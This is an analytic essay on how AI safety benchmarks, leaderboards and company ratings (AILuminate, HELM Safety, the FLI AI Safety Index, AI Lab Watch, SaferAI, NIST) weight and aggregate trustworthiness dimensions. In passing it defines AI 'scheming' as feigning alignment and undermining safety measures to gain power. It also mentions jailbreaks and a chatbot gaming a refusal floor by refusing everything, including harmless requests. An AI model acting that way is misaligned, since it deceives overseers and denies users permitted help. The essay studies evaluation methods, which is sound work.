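These cases show that each condition guards against something the others don't, but not that a gain on one can never outweigh a loss on another. A hospital has to divide its budget between the kitchen and the operating theatre, even though better meals don't make surgery safer. The argument is strongest for Karnatak and colleagues' yes-or-no question of whether a user is justified in relying on a particular answer. A buyer choosing between two imperfect systems may find that both fail, and then has to compare the failures.

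They also leave the required level of each condition to be judged in context, so an evaluator who follows them has to choose three thresholds instead of weights. Their argument covers only the grounds for believing what a system tells its users, so extending it to privacy or environmental harm would take further work.

Some rules lie between a plain average and a floor. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach of Confiance.ai, a French government-backed programme on AI for safety-critical systems. The evaluator arranges the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, picks a measure for each, converts the measures to a scale from 0 to 1 that represents how satisfied the stakeholders are, and then combines them. Mattioli and colleagues criticise the weighted sum because it treats the attributes as independent.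 They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to each attribute and to every combination of attributes.

For system X, the Choquet integral is

0.2 + (0.9 − 0.2) × *μ*

The first term is the level X reaches on all three dimensions. The second is the extra amount it reaches on safety and privacy only, multiplied by *μ*, the weight of those two together. To find *μ*, the evaluator can ask stakeholders what overall score they would give a system that scored 1 on safety and privacy but 0 on fairness. If they answer 2/3, X scores 0.67, as it does under the arithmetic mean. If they answer 0, X scores 0.2, its fairness score. Y scores 0.65 whatever the value of *μ*, so it ranks above X if *μ* is below about 0.64.

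This makes the disagreement between the rules much easier to discuss, because people can sensibly answer a question about a specific hypothetical system. The drawback is the number of questions, since three dimensions need six weights and eight need 254. Evaluators can simplify the model by ignoring interactions among larger groups. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as "work in progress".

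### The case against floors

A floor makes the verdict change abruptly at one point on a scale, and hardly anyone's values change that way. With a floor of 0.6 on each dimension, a system that scores 0.59, 0.95 and 0.95 fails, while one that scores 0.6 on all three passes. The first system would get the same verdict if its lowest score were 0.1.

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose the laboratory requires chatbots to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and tests each chatbot on 200 prompts. A chatbot that would refuse 91% of all such requests still fails the test about 26% of the time, and one that would refuse 89% passes about 38% of the time. A chatbot that is truly above four such floors by the same small margin fails at least one of them about 70% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Averaging the scores would cancel out some of these errors.

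The lowest-score rule has a similar problem. If a system's true score is 80 on each of four dimensions, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest measured score will average about 77. With eight dimensions, it will average about 76. An evaluator who tests more dimensions will therefore tend to report lower scores for equally good systems.

More testing reduces random error but not bias. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, which tests whether AI models harm people by withholding medical help. An automated judge gave a harm score of zero to 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. If the laboratory used that judge to enforce a limit on such harm, it could pass chatbots that a physician would fail, no matter how many questions the test included.

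A chatbot could also meet a floor on refusals by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, avoids this by taking a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that refusals get more weight because of the nature of the harms, which are limited to those nearly everyone condemns. The rule is still compensatory, so a model can make up for some harmful answers by answering more harmless requests. An evaluator who found that unacceptable could set a floor on refusals and then rank the models that passed by how many harmless requests they answered.

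The objection about small differences applies to every pass mark, not just to floors. Alder needs a composite score of 80 for a B, so it can miss the grade by a tenth of a point even if the score is a weighted sum. A hospital has to draw a line somewhere, because it either buys the chatbot or doesn't. Each floor adds another line, which is a reason to use few floors and to place each one carefully.

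### Where a pass mark should lie

A pass mark can cause two kinds of mistake. A false pass lets through an unsafe system, at a cost of *C*ₚ, and a false fail rejects a safe one, at a cost of *C*_f. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the system is unsafe. Passing it has an expected cost of *pC*ₚ, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_f. The evaluator should pass the system when

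*pC*ₚ < (1 − *p*)*C*_f

which rearranges to

*p* < *C*_f / (*C*ₚ + *C*_f)

If passing an unsafe system is as bad as failing a safe one, the system should pass when it is more likely to be safe than unsafe. If passing an unsafe system is nine times as bad, the system should pass only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 0.1.

We can turn this into a pass mark by assuming again that "unsafe" means refusing less than 90% of harmful requests, and that every refusal rate was equally likely before the test. The last two columns of the table give the refusal rate a chatbot needs to pass.

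| False pass compared with false fail | Highest acceptable *p* | Pass mark with 200 prompts | Pass mark with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.1 | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| 99 times as bad | 0.01 | 95.0% | 92.2% |

Alder refused 92% of the test prompts. If the test had 200 prompts, there is about a 20% chance that Alder's true refusal rate is below the 90% floor. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 2%. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, Alder should fail the smaller test and pass the larger one. The pass mark should therefore be above the floor, by a margin that depends on how precise the test is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

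Mattioli and colleagues suggest that the skills and knowledge of AI and safety engineers may be enough to set appropriate thresholds. The formula supports this only in part, because engineers are well placed to estimate *p*, but the ratio of the two costs is a value judgment. The two errors also affect different people. A false pass harms patients, while a false fail loses the supplier a sale and also harms patients if the hospital has nothing better to offer them. If they would turn to a worse chatbot instead, a false fail does more harm and the pass mark should be lower.

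### Who should weigh the two mistakes?

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

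Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide how to act. One batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake would be much worse in the first case, so no single standard of evidence can suit both uses. On this view, Alder's laboratory should report a 2% chance that the true refusal rate is below 90%, and each hospital should judge how much harm an error would do there. A hospital where Alder only explains visiting hours could then accept a weaker result than one where Alder advises on doses.

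Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she pointed out that scientists also risk mistakes in earlier steps, such as choosing a method or classifying the evidence. She discussed studies in which experts examined the same slides of livers from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. An expert who counts borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms and miss fewer cancers.

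Anyone labelling Alder's answers faces the same choice whenever an answer is borderline. The laboratory can publish its labelling rules and error rates, which gives hospitals much of what Jeffrey wanted them to have, but few hospitals will relabel thousands of answers to suit their own priorities. His division of labour also does not extend to public grades and legal thresholds, where a single cutoff has to serve many people with different stakes.

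### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate is a family of safety tests for AI systems from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. The general-purpose chatbot benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and privacy. Its official test in each language uses 12,000 unpublished prompts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate* that the single overall grade is meant to help non-experts answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave such decisions to others. AILuminate does so in part, because buyers still decide which grades are good enough.

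The grade depends on the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standard. Only the top grade has an absolute cut-off. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference score. That score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring "accessible" models, which are relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference system's share is 2% |
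|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference share | up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times | between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | from 1.5 times to less than 3 times | from 3% to less than 6% |
| Poor | at least 3 times | 6% or more |

AILuminate's overall grade has no floor for individual hazards, because it pools the responses to all the prompts. Suppose each hazard had 1,000 prompts, and a chatbot violated the standard in 12% of its responses on self-harm but only 0.5% on each of the other eleven hazards. Its overall share of violations would be about 1.5%, which earns a Good if the reference share is 2%. AILuminate also publishes a separate grade for each hazard, but a buyer who relied on the overall grade would miss the problem.

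The evaluator is a good example of Douglas's point. It is a set of AI models that label responses as violating or not, and its designers tuned it to miss as few violations as possible. As a result, it often labels acceptable responses as violations. Ghosh and colleagues note that the same bias affects the reference models, which reduces its effect on the grades. But the bias doesn't cancel out completely. If the evaluator catches every violation and also flags 2% of acceptable responses, a system with a true violation rate of 1% scores about 3.0%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% scores about 5.9%. The system has a quarter of the reference's violations but appears to have slightly more than half, so it gets a Good instead of a Very Good. The cut-off for an Excellent is absolute, so the bias in the reference's score can't offset the bias in the system's. With that evaluator, even a perfect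 system would score 2% and miss an Excellent by a wide margin. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the range of error for one system can span several grades.

An MLCommons working group designed the benchmark. Anyone could join, though most participants were researchers and engineers, and the group made design decisions by consensus. In explaining the grades, Ghosh and colleagues don't name anyone who chose the multiples of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, or derive them from the consequences of mistakes. They say the 0.1% was stricter than any system could then meet, to encourage progress. They acknowledge that there was no public comment period and that the prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms. Some of the paper's contributors worked for Google and Meta, whose models the benchmark grades.

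According to MLCommons, the cut-offs were the same in 2026, even as the benchmarks spread. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the AILuminate family. A draft benchmark measures how far jailbreaks reduce a system's safety, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* applies the same relative scale to a Chinese practice test.

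Relative grades are useful because the standard rises as the reference models improve. If the reference share fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stayed at 2% would drop from Good to Fair. Buyers can also use the grades to compare a system with the available alternatives and judge what they would give up by rejecting it. But a patient who gets dangerous advice is no safer if other chatbots give it just as often. If every accessible model were dangerous, at least two of them would still get a Good. A hospital that needs to know whether Alder is safe enough has to look at the actual percentage of violations and decide how many it is willing to risk.

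## How do leaderboards and company ratings justify their weights?

The people who rank AI systems and companies give different reasons for their weights. Some take a plain average because it is simple or looks neutral. Others rely on a panel of experts, on one author's priorities, or on risk management in older industries such as aviation. Some give no reason. None of the evaluators discussed here derives weights from data on harm, so it matters who chose the weights and what they had at stake.

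### Plain averages

A plain average often comes without an explanation, perhaps because it doesn't seem to need one. The DecodingTrust leaderboard averages eight scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates AI developers on what they disclose and gives one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. A topic with 20 indicators therefore counts twice as much as a topic with ten.

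The same centre's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) began in November 2022 with seven metrics, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and toxicity, according to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). Its developers replaced mean win rates with mean scores on a new leaderboard in 2025, partly so that a model's rank would not depend on the other models it is compared with. That is a good reason to drop win rates, but it doesn't justify giving every test equal weight in the mean.

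*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) weights five safety benchmarks equally without giving a reason. It tested 24 models, put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged each model's scores. A gain of 0.1 on BBQ, a test of social bias, therefore makes up for a loss of 0.1 on HarmBench, which includes requests for help with chemical weapons. The benchmarks also overlap, so some harms count more often than others. Four of the five cover violence, but only two cover deception.

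The choice of prompts also had a large effect on scores. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran a version of HarmBench with jailbreaks added. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.849 to 0.765, which reversed their order. Using this version in the average would have lowered Haiku's overall score by 0.058 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.017.

### Seven experts and six domains

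The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves much of the weighting to experts. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six "domains", which are dimensions in the sense used so far:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities.
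- Current Harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers companies' published policies for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers transparency, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

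The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

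If *g*ᵣⱼ is reviewer *r*'s grade for a company in domain *j*, and *n*ⱼ reviewers graded that domain, the company's overall score is

*S* = (1/6) Σⱼ [(1/*n*ⱼ) Σᵣ *g*ᵣⱼ]

The six domains therefore count equally, and the institute gives no reason for this. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1.7%. But the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, because it wanted reviewers to be able to emphasise the aspects "they deemed most critical".

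This flexibility lets a reviewer respond to a serious incident that nobody foresaw when writing the list of indicators, or give little weight to a good score on a poor benchmark. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

The new indicator on military use shows how this can happen. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral are seeking defence partnerships, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They may have had grounds, since Anthropic moved into national-security work early and reports linked the company to a strike on a school. With a fixed weight, though, they would have had to apply the indicator to all nine companies.

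The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. That may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it hides how much they disagreed. An average of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

Existential Safety needed a separate justification. The institute says its domains echo the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a G7 reporting scheme, but notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety. It includes the domain because it considers planning for existential risk urgent, and it cites prominent researchers who agree. Their agreement is some evidence that the risk is serious, but it doesn't justify giving the domain a sixth of the total rather than a tenth or a half.

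| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
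| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The boundaries between grades also matter. The institute seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the index marks its C as a decline from the previous edition. An extra 0.12 points in a single domain would have prevented the decline. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table.

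### What other weights would do to the index

The institute publishes domain results only as letter grades, so nobody outside it can reweight the index exactly. The figures below are this reference's own approximations, calculated by converting the grades to numbers on the usual American scale (3.3 for a B+, 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F). In each of the last two columns, one domain gets half the weight and the other five share the rest equally.

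| Company | Published score | From letters, equal weights | Current Harms 50% | Existential Safety 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
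| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Changing the weights is very unlikely to alter the top three. Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than each of the six companies below it in every domain, so it would rank above them under any weighting.

Anthropic's first place is nearly as safe, because its letter grade matches or beats every other company's in every domain. It could lose first place only because of Risk Assessment, where the institute puts OpenAI ahead although both companies got a C+. Two C+ scores can differ by at most 0.4 points. Even with a lead that large, OpenAI would need Risk Assessment to have about 57% of the weight to come first, if the other domains shared the rest equally.

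Fourth place is much less certain. Alibaba Cloud leads Meta by 1.0 on Current Harms, while Meta leads by an average of 0.64 on the other five domains. If *w* is the weight on Current Harms, they tie when

1.0*w* = 0.64(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.39. Alibaba Cloud therefore overtakes Meta once Current Harms counts for about 39% of the total instead of one sixth. Allowing for rounding, and using the published overall scores as a check, the tie could lie anywhere between about 38% and 49%. Some buyers would accept weights in that range. Current Harms is the domain about demonstrated outcomes, and a hospital may care more about how a chatbot behaves than about how its developer treats whistleblowers.

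Z.ai scores only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. Their letter grades differ only in Governance, where Alibaba Cloud does better, so Z.ai must score higher in at least one other dimension, but by too little to change the letter grade. A slightly higher weight on Governance would reverse their order. For instance, if Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.35 points in Governance, a weight of 19% would be enough.

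Including Existential Safety affects the grades much more than the ranking. If a company's published score is *S* and its score for Existential Safety is *e*, its average on the other five domains is (6*S* − *e*)/5. Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety puts *e* between 1.3 and 1.7, so removing that domain would raise its average from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-. OpenAI would rise to a C+. The order of the nine companies would stay the same, except possibly for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A reader who considers existential risk far-fetched therefore has good reason to reject the grades but can still accept most of the ranking.

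### One author's priorities

Zach Stein-Perlman, who rated companies on his website AI Lab Watch, made no claim to neutrality. He introduced himself there as someone worried that powerful AI would cause an existential catastrophe. According to an archived copy, AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories with these weights:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
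| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

("Scheming" means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals and undermines safety measures in order to gain power.)

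Stein-Perlman called the weights "largely judgment calls". He based them on how important each item was for safety at the time and how much signal it provided. Combining the two makes the weights harder to interpret. Planning might get only 6% because plans matter little, or because outsiders can't tell a good plan from a bad one. A reader who disagreed about the importance of planning wouldn't know how much to change the weight.

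When Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why the site displayed so many of them, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% would actually mean. That question applies to any composite score, and it is hard to answer when both the scores and the weights are judgment calls.

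His weights had a limited effect on the ranking. With equal weights, the three leaders would have kept the same order, scoring about 26%, 20% and 15%. Google DeepMind would have overtaken Anthropic only if planning had counted for about 39%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. Second place was easier to change, since OpenAI would have passed Google DeepMind if information sharing had counted for about 23% instead of 8%.

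A single author can at least tell readers plainly whose priorities the weights reflect, but the rating then depends on that person's time. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so weights meant to show what mattered "currently" no longer do.

### Borrowing from older industries

SaferAI, a French non-profit, bases its rating on an outside standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria from a risk-management framework that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper's reason for using these criteria is that regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, which describes an earlier version of the rating, likewise appeals to the maturity of the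 risk-management literature.

This is a better reason than most for including these criteria. An airline or a nuclear operator has to decide how much risk it will accept and who can stop an unsafe operation, and it is reasonable to ask the same of an AI company. But this doesn't show how to weight the criteria. Stelling and colleagues weight their four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) equally, and weight the individual criteria by "our assessment" of how important each is for effective risk management.

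A score sheet from July 2025 shows how detailed such judgments can be. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), risk identification gets 25% of the total, and 20% of that goes to finding unknown risks. The weight is then split 70% to 30% between a company's own work and that of third parties. Within the company's own work, method gets 70% and expertise gets 30%. The company's method for finding unknown risks therefore makes up

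0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245

or about 2.5% of the total. Its coverage of risks already in the literature makes up 5%. Someone who fears surprises more than familiar dangers might reverse those figures, and nothing in the history of aviation would prove them wrong.

With all four dimensions weighted equally, Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%. OpenAI scored 6 percentage points higher on risk identification and 7 higher on risk analysis, while Anthropic scored 3 higher on treatment and 14 higher on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

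Stelling and colleagues give readers much more to check than the AI Safety Index does. They publish the weights and, for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, a score with the quotations and reasoning behind it. They also acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to be useful, and no set of weights can correct for that.

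### Who has a stake in the result?

When experts set the weights at their discretion, whoever picks the experts influences the weights. The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, but it has a strong position of its own. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said alongside the results that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Several reviewers also campaign or speak publicly about AI risk, including Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the subject.

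Strong views aren't a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and it would be hard to find AI safety experts without them. But a panel of privacy lawyers and patients' advocates would probably emphasise different indicators. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

Some of its indicators also reward cooperation or agreement with particular policies. One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with that policy could lose credit on the second indicator even if it tells the public everything it knows about its models.

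SaferAI has a more direct connection to one of the companies it rated. It helped G42, an Emirati company, write its safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 came third of twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its place depends on its high score for governance, and Meta would overtake it if governance had less than about 14% of the weight. Even without favouritism, a company that gets help from the people who wrote the criteria is likely to do well on them.

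Stanford CRFM produced HELM Arabic, a leaderboard for Arabic-language models, with Arabic.AI, the company whose model came first. That model scored highest on six of the seven benchmarks, so the choice of weights can hardly explain its lead. The choice of benchmarks and eligible models could have mattered more. For example, the leaderboard excluded models whose extended "thinking" mode can't be switched off. CRFM publishes every request and response so that others can reproduce the results, which helps to answer suspicions that such choices favored Arabic.AI.

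Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding or institutional affiliation, so no sponsor could have influenced it. The methodology chapter of the AI Safety Index covers reviewers' conflicts of interest but not who pays for the index.

Rated companies have few formal ways to object. The institute invites them to answer its survey before the reviewers grade them, and its website gives an address for feedback and corrections. Its methodology mentions no right to comment on draft grades or to appeal. At SaferAI, as Stelling and colleagues describe the process, its own researchers score the companies and review the scores. A company can publicly dispute a SaferAI score by pointing to the quotation and reasoning behind it, which it can't do with a confidential grade from an unnamed reviewer.

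If companies had a formal right to object, they would use it to argue for weights that suit them. A sensible rule would let them correct facts, such as whether a policy exists, without giving them a say in how much the policy counts. People who might be harmed by a company's models have at least as good a claim as the company to be heard on the weights, but none of these ratings describes a way for them to take part.

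### Is a rating only an opinion?

All of these evaluators can defend their weights by saying that a private rating is only an opinion, which readers may ignore. A restaurant critic doesn't need permission to care more about the food than the service, and anyone who disagrees can write another review.

The variety of ratings supports this defence. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments in the companies' frameworks, while the others also count things such as published research. Readers who compare the three can see how much the ratings depend on what each evaluator chose to measure.

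However, the ratings are less independent than they look. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It also takes some evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch and uses TrustLLM and HELM Safety as indicators of current harms. One evaluator's judgment can therefore affect several ratings and outlast the project it came from. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a month before the latest AI Safety Index appeared.

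Readers also need to know the basis for an opinion before they can discount it. Someone who disagrees with Stein-Perlman about planning can change the 6% weight and recalculate. With the AI Safety Index, readers can do this approximately for the six domains, but they can't change the weights within a domain because nobody has published them. The institute could fix much of this by publishing numerical domain scores and the spread of the reviewers' grades, which wouldn't require naming anyone.

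The evaluators want people to act on their assessments. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use such assessments to check legal compliance and investors to use them to judge risk. They also hope that concern for reputation will push companies to improve. The Future of Life Institute wants closer contact with the policymakers who rely on its index. These aims are reasonable, but an evaluator who wants to change how companies behave can't fully justify its weights by saying that nobody is obliged to use its ratings.

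Journalists tend to pass on the grades and leave out the qualifications. The headline of Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025), an article in *Fortune*, said that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on "an existential safety index", but the article explains that the grades also covered subjects such as current harms. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings scored written policies, but Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) used them to report that AI companies as a whole were nowhere near having strong risk management.

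One reviewer's opinion can also be presented as the whole panel's. In the detailed findings of the 2026 index, one reviewer judges that Anthropic's retreat from its commitments has undermined safety frameworks across the board. The summary attributes this view to "reviewers" and applies it to four companies, and Axios reported it as the panel's view. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell how many of the seven reviewers agreed.

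The defence is weakest when a buyer acts on a rating. If Alder's hospital chose its supplier by the supplier's grade in the AI Safety Index, it would be giving Existential Safety and Current Harms equal weight, even if nobody there had considered the weights. The institute would still be entitled to its opinion, but the hospital would have to explain to its patients why it had adopted that opinion. It could cite the expert panel to justify its view of the evidence, but not to justify the equal weights, which the panel didn't choose.

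## How do standards bodies deal with trade-offs between dimensions?

Standards bodies mostly let the organisations that use their standards decide how to weight the dimensions. The best-known American example is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

### What NIST's framework settles

NIST gives two of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI a special place. Being valid and reliable is necessary for trustworthiness, so excellent privacy can't make up for a system doing its job badly. Being accountable and transparent relates to all the other characteristics, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is private, secure or fair. NIST also wants organisations to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death.

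This rules out some choices. If a rival to Alder never leaked personal data but gave wrong answers a third of the time, the hospital would struggle to call it trustworthy while claiming to follow NIST. But while the framework requires a minimum level of accuracy, it leaves the hospital to decide what that level is.

The framework also contains two ideas about aggregation that are hard to combine. The first is that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which implies that Alder's supplier should work first on fairness, its lowest score at 70. The second is that organisations should balance the characteristics, and NIST accepts that some matter more than others in a given setting. That could justify leaving fairness at 70 to protect safety. One way to reconcile the two ideas is to set a minimum score for each characteristic and allow trade-offs above it, but the hospital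 would have to choose the minimums.

NIST says that techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect fairness. Suppose only a few hundred of the hospital's patients speak Dari. Stripping identifying details from their records could leave too little information to make Alder accurate for them, but keeping the details could expose the patients. NIST says that the resolution of such trade-offs depends on the values at stake and should be "transparent and appropriately justifiable", and that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy a system.

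Two hospitals could follow this advice carefully and make opposite choices about the Dari speakers' records. NIST has a good reason to allow that, since it knows nothing about either hospital's patients. But this means that when a hospital says it follows the framework, patients learn very little about how it treats them.

### A change of list from the White House

In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to revise the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision is in progress, according to a note that now accompanies the framework.

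The instruction names topics rather than characteristics, so all seven characteristics could stay. Fairness looks most likely to change. The 2023 text explains fairness in terms of equality and equity, and says organisations should manage systemic bias, which can exist in an institution's practices without anyone intending to discriminate. A revised text could keep "fair" as a heading and still change what an evaluator looks for under it. The climate change part of the instruction would affect the characteristics less, because environmental impact was never one of them.

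Calling the change political interference in a technical document is a weak objection if the list was a value judgment to begin with. NIST's engineers know more than the White House about measuring bias, but this doesn't entitle them to decide how much equity matters. An elected president has at least some claim to decide what a federal agency promotes, and the next president would have the same claim to put the topics back. A hospital can keep testing for bias in the meantime, because the framework is voluntary.

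### Consensus on a European committee

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the main standards to support the EU's AI Act through JTC 21, a joint AI committee they set up in June 2021. These standards will carry more weight than NIST's advice. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

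In February 2026, the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. National standards bodies appoint experts, who write a draft in working groups. CEN and CENELEC then hold a public enquiry, and their national members normally take a formal vote on the final text. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the standards. The Commission checks the finished standard and decides whether to cite it.

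The enquiry is the public's main chance to object. For the standard on quality management, it lasted 12 weeks, during which countries voted and sent comments. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, seventeen partner or liaison organisations could also comment. They include the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in a member country can comment even if they don't belong to its national standards body.

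In standardisation, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, on any substantial issue, from an important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, but it gives a determined group a good chance of blocking a clause.

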